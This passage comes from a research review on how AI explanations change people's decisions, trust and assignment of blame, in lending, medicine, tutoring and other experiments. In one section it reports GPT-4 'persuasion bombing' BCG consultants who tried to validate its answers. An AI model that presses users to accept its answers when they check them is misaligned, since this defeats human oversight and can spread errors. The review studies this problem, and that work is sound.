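Explanations may also change how people judge cases that the AI never assessed. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021) studied this with an investment game. An investor and a borrower each start with 10 units of money. If the investor keeps the money, both end up with 10. If the investor lends it, the borrower can repay, leaving both with 20, or not repay, leaving the investor with nothing and the borrower with 30. The investor sees up to ten of the borrower's personal characteristics before deciding.

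The researchers recorded how participants invested and which characteristics they considered important. Participants then made a series of decisions with an AI's predictions, and some also saw LIME scores for each prediction. Afterwards, the researchers measured everyone's beliefs and investments again. Both groups had used an AI, so any difference between them was due to the scores.

People who saw the scores came to weigh the characteristics more like the AI did. They also changed their beliefs about which characteristics mattered, but unevenly. Bauer and colleagues interpret this unevenness as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits what one already thinks and discount information that doesn't. How far people changed their beliefs also depended on how accurate they thought the AI was.

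A loan officer might already suspect that older people are bad borrowers. After seeing a few explanations in which age counts against the applicant, the officer might become more certain and apply the belief to the next applicant without the AI. Another officer might see the same scores and disregard them. Overall accuracy would not reveal this effect, because it could appear long after the officer stopped using the system.

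Such a change can be for the better if the AI has found a real pattern, because its explanations could then teach people something. Lombrozo gives learning as one of the main reasons for wanting explanations. But if the model is biased, the loan officer may learn the bias.

Bauer and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive personal information out of explainable AI systems. That might stop explanations from reinforcing stereotypes, but it could also withhold the evidence a rejected applicant needs to challenge a biased decision.

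### When people challenge the AI's answer

In research reported by MIT Sloan, Katherine Kellogg and colleagues tracked 72 consultants at BCG as they used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. When the consultants tried to validate GPT-4's answers, it responded with more persuasion, which the researchers call "persuasion bombing".

The D^3 Institute at Harvard describes the model as pushing back and trying to get users to accept its answers. This could defeat a common form of human oversight, in which a professional questions the AI before acting on its advice. Further arguments from the same model may all rest on the same mistaken figure, even though they may feel like additional evidence. Looking up the figure elsewhere would be a better check than asking the model to defend it.

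The finding concerns GPT-4's replies and does not by itself show how often the consultants gave in or whether they should have. A model that dropped a correct answer at the first objection would not be very useful either. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may respond differently when people challenge them.

### Explanations that did not persuade

Some explanations sound good but don't change people's decisions. Spillner and colleagues asked 80 people to guess whether each of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries had come first or last, after reading the lyrics and hearing a 20-second clip. Participants then saw predictions from a supposed AI, which was right only half the time, and could change their answers.

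Half the participants also saw *bogus explanations*, which sound plausible but are unrelated to how the system reached its answer. The researchers made these by picking a random line from the lyrics and asking ChatGPT to write an explanation as if that line had mattered most.

Of the 40 people who saw bogus explanations, seven switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw no explanations. This difference is not statistically significant. In both groups, people switched in only about 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The group with explanations had done better before seeing any AI output, with 70% of answers right against 63%, so they may have had more reason to keep their answers. The study is too small to establish that bogus explanations reduce reliance on the AI, but it found no sign that they increase it.

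Only two of the 23 participants who commented on the explanations' plausibility called them implausible. Nobody pointed out that some explanations mentioned things the AI was not supposed to know, such as how the singer performed. People who saw explanations also reported slightly more trust in the AI, although only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. This result is consistent with the weak link between explainability and trust found in pooled studies.

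People may have resisted because they had already committed to an answer. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) found that trainee teachers in China who recorded their own judgement before seeing a misleading recommendation had about 60% lower odds of fully adopting it than those who saw the recommendation first. But committing first can't be the whole reason, because the medical students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment also answered first, and explanations still misled them. The students may have been less sure about choosing a drug than the Eurovision participants were about their taste in music.

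People may find an explanation convincing without acting on it. According to Marusich and colleagues, a study by Martens and colleagues (2025) found that 93% of general users considered a narrative more convincing than the SHAP scores behind it. The narratives also helped people understand the model's reasoning but did not make them agree with its decisions more often.

Explanations can also lead people to reject the AI's advice. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender rather than factors relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate than those made when the explanation highlighted task-relevant factors.

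### Is it a mistake to be moved by good reasons?

People should change their minds when they hear a good argument. If a doctor accepts an AI's diagnosis because the explanation mentions a symptom the doctor had overlooked, the explanation has served its purpose. On this view, increased reliance on the AI is not a concern, and calling it "persuasion" makes an ordinary response to reasons sound like manipulation.

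This defence holds only if bad reasons move people less than good ones. Suppose a reader thinks that an AI has a 70% chance of being right and then reads a convincing explanation. If the AI explains its right and wrong answers equally convincingly, the explanation is no evidence that this answer is right, so the reader should stay at 70%. Now suppose that 90% of the AI's right answers come with a convincing explanation, but only 45% of its wrong ones do. By Bayes' rule, the reader should now give the answer a probability of:

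(0.70 × 0.90) ÷ (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.45) ≈ 0.82

The numbers are invented, but the same calculation applies to any explanation. The result depends on how much more often the AI produces a convincing explanation when it is right than when it is wrong. Readers rarely know this difference and can't learn it from one explanation, however good. Khanna and colleagues' results suggest that the difference may be small for medical advice.

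Cohen and colleagues found evidence on both sides. SmarterArticles describes a further experiment in which 100 people worked on visual puzzles, either alone or with one of four kinds of AI support. People who read a language model's explanation recovered from the AI's errors only 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the AI's estimated probabilities. In another experiment, 80 people answered LSAT questions with an AI that was right 60% of the time.

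| What people saw with the LSAT questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% |
| Answer and stated probability | 47.0% |
| Answer and explanation by a human expert | 55.5% |
| Answer and explanation by a language model | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped most, and people who read them were the only group to do better than the AI. They also recovered from 47.5% of its errors, compared with 35.0% for people who saw probabilities. SmarterArticles suggests that readers can check an LSAT explanation against the passage, but have difficulty matching a description of a visual pattern to the picture. But the type of question can't be the only factor, because Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people worse at LSAT questions when the AI was wrong.

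Cohen and colleagues first titled their paper *The Persuasion Paradox*, but their August 2026 revision has a different title and doesn't mention persuasion. The differences in recovery on the visual puzzles had narrowly missed statistical significance, and the revised paper concludes that no single kind of support always works. Together with the LSAT results, this is a reason not to assume that fluent explanations always mislead.

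Good reasons can also have too much influence when there is no single right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data, to analyse a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. The analysis involved four choices, each between two defensible options. The agent made the best honest case for one option, picked by coin flip, and the specialists chose that option 86% of the time.

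Either option was reasonable, so none of them necessarily made a mistake. But each heard the best case for one side, chosen at random, and that mostly determined their analysis. The effect on their final policy recommendations was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant. The trial also doesn't show whether the arguments convinced people or they simply went along with the agent.

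More than half of the specialists considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. An employer who asked them to defend their analysis would have heard sensible reasons from a qualified person, without learning that the agent might have given equally sensible reasons for the opposite choice.

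## Who reads the explanations, and who is helped by them?

An explanation can affect only the people who read it. In most of the experiments described so far, the explanation appeared on screen whether or not people wanted it. At work, people can often choose whether to open an explanation and how closely to read it. They also differ in what they know about the subject and about AI, which may affect whether a bad explanation misleads them.

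### Choosing not to look

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) studied who asks for an explanation when it is optional. Online participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender that made real loans of $10,000. An AI rated one applicant as low risk and another as high risk. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk applicant, or override it and approve both.

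*Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), a registered study plan, aimed for 2,500 participants and included three versions of the explanation. The first described only in general terms how the AI predicted risk. The second added SHAP scores for financial factors, and the third also gave scores for race and gender.

According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Their choices depended partly on their pay. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of Chan's paper, reports that some participants got a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others got $1 if the loan was repaid. The second group was more likely to look at the ratings but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

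Chan sees this as wilful ignorance. Someone with a bonus at stake could lose money by approving the high-risk applicant. By skipping the explanation, they could follow the AI without finding out that it was biased. Participants who learned that race and gender had raised an applicant's predicted risk were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two applicants equally. Altiorem also reports this as a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%.

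To test whether people who were paid for repayment avoided explanations more simply because they saw no use for them, Chan ran a version in which the profiles showed whether each applicant's phone number was odd or even instead of their race and gender. The difference between the two pay groups almost disappeared. If the people paid for repayment had just found explanations useless, they would have avoided them more in this version too.

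But wilful ignorance explains only part of the low demand for explanations. More than half of the participants skipped the explanation, and the method of payment changed this by only about nine percentage points. Many people may not have been interested enough to read it.

Skipping the explanation did not protect people from blame. Participants could pay a small amount to reduce the bonus of someone who had followed a biased recommendation. On average, they took away 13.3% of the earnings of people whose pay depended on repayment. Penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered.

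Giving a bank's loan officers access to explanations may fail to expose discrimination, because officers with profit targets have a reason not to open them. In Harvard Business School's *D^3 Associates Spotlight Series*, Chan adds that people may prefer a system they can't see into because it shields them from scrutiny or responsibility.

### Undervaluing a useful explanation

Chan's second experiment removed the question of fairness. In its registered design, *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025), participants predicted whether a past applicant had repaid a loan. An AI had labelled the applicant "high risk", possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants could buy a one-line explanation naming the main factor behind the label.

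Participants first stated how much they would pay for it. They then learned from a private note that the applicant had spent the two years on an accredited training programme and had not been dismissed from a job. The AI had been trained on data in which such gaps usually meant a dismissal, so it might have misjudged this one. After reading the note, they stated a price again.

The note makes the explanation more useful, because a participant who has both can tell whether the AI's mistake about the gap matters:

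| Main factor behind the "high risk" label | What the note implies | Sensible prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The employment gap | The AI probably misjudged the applicant | Repaid |
| Something else, such as debt | The label still stands | Defaulted |

A participant with the note but no explanation doesn't know which row applies, while one with the explanation but no note has no particular reason to doubt the label and so should predict a default in both cases.

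As an invented example, suppose a correct prediction earns $1. Before the note arrives, the explanation would not change anyone's prediction, so it is worth nothing except to satisfy curiosity. Suppose that after the note arrives, there is a 50% chance that the gap was the main factor. The applicant has an 80% chance of having repaid if it was, and a 20% chance if it wasn't. Without the explanation, the overall chance of repayment is 50%, so the participant can only guess. With it, they will be right 80% of the time instead of 50%, so the explanation is now worth 30 cents.

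Yet the amount participants were willing to pay fell by 25.6% after they received the note. It rose only when Chan guided them through the two cases, and then by 23.7%. Chan attributes the fall to a failure of *contingent reasoning*, or working out what one would do in each possible situation before knowing which is real. Participants may have felt that they had already learned what they needed from the note.

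In the registered design, everyone saw the note after stating their first price, so some of the fall could be due to fading interest. Fading interest can't be the whole reason, because people who received guidance answered in the same order and offered more. But they may also have taken the guidance as a hint that the researcher considered the explanation worth buying.

Like the applicant who knew the correct length of the loan, a loan officer who knows something missing from the file is well placed to catch the AI's mistakes. Chan's results suggest that such an officer may want the explanation less, because they don't realise how it could help them use what they know.

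### How closely people read

People may also open an explanation and barely look at it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues compared explanation formats and were surprised by how little time many participants spent on the explanations. The 283 participants predicted whether students at Portuguese universities would graduate or drop out, using details such as grades and debts. For each of 15 students, they made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15.

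About a quarter of the participants saw no explanation. The others saw how much each factor had contributed, shown as coloured highlighting in the data table, as a bar chart or as text.

The researchers tested whether participants read the explanations by hiding an instruction in one of them to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction. This figure probably exaggerates how inattentive they were, because the researchers later judged that they had hidden the instruction too well. They had also put it in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Better evidence is that participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

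Participants spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it makes shared mistakes hard to catch. If a person and an AI have made the same mistake, the explanation may be the only warning, and the person has little reason to read it closely.

Participants did not make better decisions when they spent longer reading. They were right in 75.1% of the final choices they made within two seconds, compared with 66.8% of those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because they took longer over hard cases.

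People took about four times as long with a text explanation as with no explanation, and about three times as long with a bar chart. Both formats made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it differed from their own. Text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 22, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Experience with AI and thinking style

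Text explanations were especially persuasive to people who had no experience with AI. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, these people switched almost as often when it was wrong (73.3% of cases) as when it was right (76.7%). People with experience switched in 36.9% of cases when the AI was wrong and 51.1% when it was right, so they were more sceptical and better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

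Experience did not help participants who saw bar charts, though. The experienced ones switched more often when the AI was wrong (59.0%) than when it was right (53.0%). Each participant saw only four wrong suggestions, and some of those matched their first choice, so these percentages rest on few decisions. Spillner and colleagues also looked for these patterns only after their original plan had failed.

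Upol Ehsan and colleagues compared readers with and without training in AI and found that both groups trusted numbers too readily. Technical knowledge may help people question prose without making them as critical of a chart or a score.

The effect of explanations may also depend on how people like to think. In studies at the University of Cagliari, it varied with how much people enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. Thinking style also seems to influence which explanations people want. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) found that people who scored higher on a test of deliberate thinking had a stronger preference for specific details in explanations of loan decisions, but not in explanations of online advertising.

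Preferences also depended on whether the loan was approved. For approvals, people preferred a ranking of the important factors to a counterfactual, but for refusals they had no clear favourite. The researchers asked what a hypothetical consumer would want, so the answers reflect people's own preferences only indirectly. People also do not necessarily make better decisions with the explanations they prefer, as the experiment on the fat content of meals showed.

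### Doctors and lay people

Knowledge of the subject should help readers more than knowledge of AI, because it gives them something to check an explanation against. It also changes what they want from an explanation. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of how people use AI at work, experts wanted brief signals that would support or challenge their own judgement, while less experienced workers wanted fuller reasons that would help them learn.

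The largest comparison of experts and lay people is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), a study by Xu, Hu and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere. The researchers asked 623 lay people to judge whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images with and without help from an AI that classified ten of them correctly. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and confidence score. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images.

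| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map as well | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images as well | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Language model's explanation as well | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

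The language model's explanations helped most when the AI was right, raising accuracy by 4.8 points compared with the prediction and confidence score alone, and did most harm when it was wrong, lowering it by 6.5. If these effects stayed the same, the explanations would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But a missed melanoma is much worse than a false alarm, and most of the improvement with AI came from recognising harmless moles.

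*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes how a patient could then come to the doctor convinced of an AI's wrong diagnosis. The doctor would have to find the right diagnosis and also talk the patient out of the wrong one.

Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, which was to name the disease in each photograph themselves. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with just the prediction and confidence score and 17.7 points with the language model's explanation, but the difference could be due to chance. Wrong AI predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them.

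In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that expertise matters because doctors already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while lay people may use the same explanation to form a first opinion. This fits the theory that explanations help when readers can verify the answer.

However, the evidence that doctors resist wrong advice is weaker than it looks. The doctors were right 11.5% of the time to begin with, so wrong advice could have led many of them to replace one wrong diagnosis with another without changing their accuracy.

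For a fairer comparison, the researchers gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. They classed anyone who was never right when the AI was wrong as "deferential", and found that students were about seven percentage points more likely than doctors to be deferential. But people can also meet this definition through lack of skill. If the AI was wrong on two cases, someone who ignored it completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of getting both wrong and being classed as deferential.

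The language model's explanations seemed to give doctors a better sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 without AI. An explanation that doesn't improve a diagnosis could still help if it prompts an unsure doctor to ask for a second opinion.

### Specialists

Explanations can also improve specialists' decisions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) tested 76 dermatologists with and without explanations of an AI's predictions. The explanations raised their accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the predictions alone. The gain was unrelated to experience among the 61 dermatologists for whom this comparison was possible.

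A smaller study of breast cancer care is much harder to interpret. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan asked 28 health professionals, about 60% of them radiologists, to judge whether ultrasound images showed healthy tissue, a benign tumour or a malignant one. The participants first worked alone, then went through four stages with an AI that was right 81% of the time. In the first stage, they saw only the AI's diagnosis. The later stages added its probability for each answer, then the location of the suspected tumour, and finally the areas where the AI's confidence was higher or lower.

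When the AI gave its answer a probability below 90%, the clinicians trusted it less than when they saw no probability (by 0.16 points on a five-point scale), agreed with it less and took longer to decide. When the probability was high, trust rose by only 0.10 points, which was not statistically significant, although the increase is described as substantial in the paper's abstract.

Another claim in the abstract is that high probabilities led to overreliance and made the clinicians less accurate. The figures behind this claim probably contain a misprint. They show a significant fall in accuracy of 1.5 percentage points with high probabilities, and a fall of 8.7 points with low probabilities that is far from significant. Both estimates come from the same analysis, so their margins of error should be similar and the larger fall should be the more significant one. Swapping either the two falls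 or the two significance levels would make the figures consistent, but the first correction would support the claim and the second would undermine it.

The clinicians all went through the stages in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. Stress rose significantly when the AI showed the tumour's location, but the clinicians had already judged 30 images by then. The study also compares small groups. It reports that female oncologists considered AI the most useful, but it included only about five oncologists of each sex.

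### Tutors who rejected good advice

Professional experience can also lead people to reject advice they should take. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. They defined effective praise as sincere, specific and focused on effort rather than talent. The AI was right 80% of the time. Each participant judged 20 cases without AI, 20 with only the AI's answer, and 20 with each of three kinds of explanation: text, highlighted words, or both.

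| What people saw | Tutors' errors when AI was wrong | Online workers' errors when AI was wrong | Tutors' errors when AI was right | Online workers' errors when AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| AI's answer only | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Answer and text | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| Answer and highlighting | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
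| Answer, text and highlighting | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

Averaged over all five conditions, the tutors made errors in 66% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 74% for the online workers. Where the AI was right, the tutors made errors in 19.5% of cases and the online workers in 13.1%. Chen and colleagues call these rates overreliance and underreliance, but the averages include the condition without AI, where people had no advice to follow or reject.

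The tutors resisted wrong advice better than the online workers did, but they also rejected more correct advice. Because the AI was usually right, the tutors' overall accuracy was lower, at 71.2% compared with 74.7%. Their discernment was slightly higher with every type of AI support, though. With only the AI's answer, for example, it was 13.4 points for the tutors and 11.1 for the online workers.

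Text explanations made the tutors less cautious. When the AI was wrong, their error rate rose from 66.0% with the answer alone to 75.0% with a text explanation, which was not significantly different from the online workers' rate. Both groups also took longer with text explanations, and no type of explanation significantly improved accuracy.

The tutors may not have been experts in this task. Without AI, they were no more accurate than the online workers, perhaps because everyone had just completed a short course on effective praise. They were also much younger, with an average age of 22, compared with 39 for the online workers. The study therefore can't show whether expertise, age or something else made them more independent.

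### Why studies disagree

Differences between readers may account for some of the mixed results in earlier research. In Xu and colleagues' study, adding a language model's explanation to the prediction raised lay people's overall gain by 2.9 points and lowered doctors' by 8.1. An experiment that pooled both groups could show almost no effect. Most experiments avoid this problem by testing only novices, but their results may not apply to doctors or loan officers.

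A useful explanation can look useless if many people don't read it. If it improved accuracy by ten percentage points among those who read it, but only 40% did, the average gain would be just four points. Better wording would do little for the people who skipped it. A researcher who measured only accuracy could not tell whether many people had skipped a useful explanation or everyone had read one that helped hardly anyone.

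Expertise may protect people only when it gives them a way to check the explanation. A doctor can compare a description of a rash with the photograph and with what they know about the disease. In the MIT Solve experiment, screeners could not check the AI's rationales this way on subjective criteria, and the rationales influenced experts and non-experts about equally. This difference in ease of checking could explain why some studies find a benefit from expertise and others do not, but no experiment here varied both expertise and ease of checking.

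Studies also need many more participants to find out who benefits from explanations than to find out whether they work on average. If half the participants are experts and half are novices, the difference between the effects on the two groups has twice the standard error of the average effect. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes about four times as many participants.

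Few of these studies were that large. Xu and colleagues divided their 153 doctors among four kinds of AI support and two orders of presentation, which left about 19 in each group. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding the language model's explanation runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4. The evidence on lay people is stronger, because there were four times as many lay people as doctors and the extra harm from these explanations when the AI was wrong was statistically significant.

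## Do explanations change who is held responsible?

When a decision made with an AI's help goes wrong, people may hold the user, the developer, the organisation or even the AI responsible. An explanation could shift responsibility towards the AI by making it look like a decision-maker with its own reasons, or towards the user by giving them a chance to notice the mistake. In experiments so far, simply adding an explanation has had no consistent effect on blame, but people blamed the developer and the user more when an explanation revealed discrimination.

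### Four meanings of "responsible"

Being responsible for an outcome can mean having caused it, deserving blame for it, owing others an account of it, or being legally liable for it. Different parties can be responsible in each sense. Suppose again that a clerk types 48 months instead of 18 and the bank's model refuses the loan. The clerk and the model both helped cause the refusal. The clerk deserves blame if they were careless, but not if the applicant's handwriting was illegible. The head of lending owes the applicant an account of the decision, even though they never saw the file. If a court awards compensation, the bank will normally pay it.

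People distinguish between causing harm and deserving blame. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), a user told an AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the AI did so. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI 62 for causing the losses but 47 for blame. They rated the user 82 for causing the losses and 87 for blame.

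*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) draws on earlier work to define accountability. An accountable person has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, which can question them, judge them and impose consequences. An AI can produce an explanation, but punishing it would achieve nothing.

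Experiments do not always distinguish these meanings. Some measure blame, some measure "responsibility" in general, and one measured mainly credit, so their results are not directly comparable.

### How people decide whom to blame

In their *path model* of 2014, the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues described how people come to blame someone. People first notice that an event violates a norm, and they ask who caused it. If someone caused it on purpose, blame depends on their reasons. If it was an accident, blame depends on whether the person was obliged to prevent it and able to do so. In *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) sum up these two conditions as "should" and "could".

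Suppose a man picks a mushroom that an app has classified as edible and gives it to a friend, who falls ill. He was obliged to be careful with his friend's health. People will blame him for not showing the mushroom to an expert if he could easily have done so, but they will blame him less if even an expert would have mistaken it for edible.

The model leads to opposite predictions about explanations, because an explanation can change how much capacity each party seems to have. An AI that gives reasons may look as if it understands the task and could have avoided the mistake, so people would blame it more. But seeing those reasons also gives the user a better chance of noticing the mistake, which would lead people to blame the user more and the AI less.

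The prediction about users should hold only if the explanation made the mistake easier to find. A path drawn through a maze does this, but a list of SHAP scores usually doesn't.

Both effects could also occur at once and cancel out. An experiment that finds no change in blame might therefore miss two real effects, unless it also measures how capable the AI and the user seemed.

### The case that explanations draw blame away from people

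Lima and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations may make it harder to trace responsibility back to humans, whereas many supporters of explainable AI expect explanations to make it easier.

One argument starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that blame is a response to the reasons behind someone's conduct. If a bank's system refuses a loan and lists its reasons, people may see it as acting on reasons and may blame it when those reasons are bad. They may also think the system more capable than it is, since people tend to rely too much on AI that explains itself, and under the path model of blame, seeming capable attracts blame.

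Explanations could also make the people affected by a decision seem responsible for it. After a counterfactual explanation, a refused applicant may seem to have control, and to be at fault if the next application fails too. Lima and colleagues call this control false. Applicants who learn that they have too little collateral cannot get more just by knowing the reason.

Designers could exploit both effects because they choose what an explanation contains. They could emphasise the system's part in the decision, or the applicant's, and leave out their own. Lima and colleagues connect this with "agency laundering", in which people use an algorithm to distance themselves from a morally suspect action. They recommend interpretable models, which draw more attention to the designers' choices. Where post-hoc explanations are necessary, they want designers to test whether the explanations lead readers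 to think the AI is responsible.

There was little direct evidence for this argument when they made it. They could cite studies in which people blamed AI systems, and studies in which a person's reasons affected how much blame that person received, but these did not compare explained AI with unexplained AI. One early study supported part of the argument by finding that people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake.

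The wording of an explanation may also affect who is held responsible. According to *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), describing an AI as an agent affects how people assign responsibility to it and to the people who made it. A narrative explanation might use such language, as in "the system considered your income and decided against you", while a bar chart of the same factors does not.

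### What happens to blame placed on an AI

Lima and colleagues argue that it matters whether people blame an AI, even though an AI is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it and it cannot pay compensation. They say that public opinion affects how governments regulate AI, and that people may not accept laws that clash with their sense of who is at fault.

In the United States, jurors also have a more direct influence, because they often decide how to divide the fault for an accident. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. At first the participants could divide the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself, and 36% put some on the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI could not legally bear any fault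 and asked them to divide the fault again.

Some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases in which a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. The method matters because the victim's share can go up even if a juror's opinion of the victim relative to the others stays the same. Suppose a juror gives the AI 30% of the fault, the company 42%, the user 14% and the victim 14%. If the juror then removes the AI and keeps the other shares in proportion, the company has 60% and the user and the victim have 20% each.

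That increase could cost the victim money, because many American states reduce compensation by the victim's share of the fault. Someone with a loss of $100,000 could recover at most $80,000. They could have recovered $86,000 if the company had taken over all of the AI's share.

Nguyen and colleagues did not vary whether the AI explained itself. But their results suggest that if explanations do lead people to blame the AI more, part of that blame may end up with the person who was harmed. A 2026 Colorado law limits this problem in cases of discrimination in important automated decisions by dividing fault among developers and deployers according to how much each contributed.

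### Observers judging a biased system

Three of the four researchers who made the theoretical argument tested it a year later in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023). Across three experiments, 1,153 people read short stories about AI decisions and rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the AI, its developer and its user deserved.

In the first story, a company used an AI to hire software developers, and the AI rejected an applicant called Taylor. One group of participants read no explanation, a second read that Taylor lacked the necessary experience, and a third read that the AI rejected her because she was a woman.

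The second experiment used a story set in a hospital. Taylor arrived with nausea and discomfort in her left arm, and an AI classified her as non-critical. It either gave no reason, cited her lack of pre-existing conditions, or cited the fact that she was a woman. After eight hours, she either saw a doctor and got medication, or had a heart attack and died. The third experiment added stories about kidney failure and explanations that cited the patient's race, which doctors have lawfully used in some decisions about kidney disease.

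Across the three experiments, an ordinary explanation did not change how much people blamed the AI, the developer or the user. A discriminatory explanation increased blame of the developer most, the user somewhat less, and the AI hardly at all. The severity of the harm affected blame of the user most. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha suggest that people blame each party for what it can control. Developers control how the system makes decisions, while users control where it is used and therefore how much harm it can do.

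The participants also rated how much of a duty each party had to ensure the decision was correct. In the hiring story, they gave the AI an average of 2.7 out of 6, compared with 4.1 for the developer and 4.0 for the user. Explanations did not change these ratings. Even if people blame an AI for harm afterwards, they expect humans to prevent it.

These results count against the idea that any explanation makes people blame an AI more. But in these stories the AI made the decision, and no loan officer or doctor read the explanation in time to overrule it. The experiments could therefore test whether explanations make an AI look like an agent, but not whether they make a user look negligent. The explanations were also only a sentence long, and a fluent narrative might have made the AI seem more like it had a mind.

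The discriminatory explanations show that an explanation's content can matter even if its mere presence does not. Taylor's rejection was the same in every version of the story, but readers who learned that the reason was her sex had evidence of a fault and looked for the people behind it. A developer who wanted to avoid blame would have a motive to choose an explanation that left out the discrimination, just as some participants in Chan's lending experiment chose not to look at explanations that might have raised a moral question.

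### Whether blaming the AI lets the developer off

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha also asked participants to give reasons for their ratings of the AI, and they classified the answers of 993 people. Some accepted that a machine could be to blame, while others rejected the idea or pointed out that people had programmed the system. A statistical model that included these categories accounted for about 44% of the variation in blame of the AI, compared with only 3% without them. The improvement is partly circular, since somebody who writes that "the system is to blame" has already said how they will rate it. Even so, people seem to disagree about whether a machine can deserve blame, and a one-sentence explanation does little to settle that.

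Participants who accepted that machines can be to blame rated the AI's blame about 1.8 points higher than others did, but they also rated the developer's blame 0.3 points higher. Leichtmann and colleagues found a similar pattern with an app for identifying mushrooms. People who blamed the AI more also tended to blame its developers more (a correlation of 0.63), while blaming the AI was almost uncorrelated with blaming oneself. Many people may see an AI's failure as its developer's failure too.

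This appears to contradict the fear that developers will blame their systems to avoid responsibility, although participants in both studies rated each party on a separate scale and so could give the AI a high rating without lowering anyone else's. When people have to divide a fixed amount of fault, as jurors do, assigning more to one party leaves less for the others. Separate scales are a reasonable way to measure moral blame but a poor way to predict who will end up paying.

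### Users imagining their own mistake

The mushroom study examined blame from the user's point of view. In the first experiment, 410 people looked at 15 photographs of mushrooms and decided which ones to pick, with advice from the app. About half saw only the app's classification, while the others also saw a heat map and similar images from the training data.

Afterwards, everyone imagined that they had followed the app's advice, given a mushroom to a friend and made the friend ill. They rated from 1 to 7 how much blame they and the AI each deserved. In the second experiment, 501 people did a similar task as part of a game, with one kind of explanation at a time.

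| Experiment | What people saw | Blame of the AI | Blame of themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Classification only | 4.15 | 5.34 |
| First | Heat map and similar images | 3.72 | 5.53 |
| Second | Classification only | 4.72 | 4.61 |
| Second | Heat map | 4.53 | 4.71 |
| Second | Similar images | 4.62 | 4.95 |
| Second | Image regions with labels | 4.60 | 4.74 |

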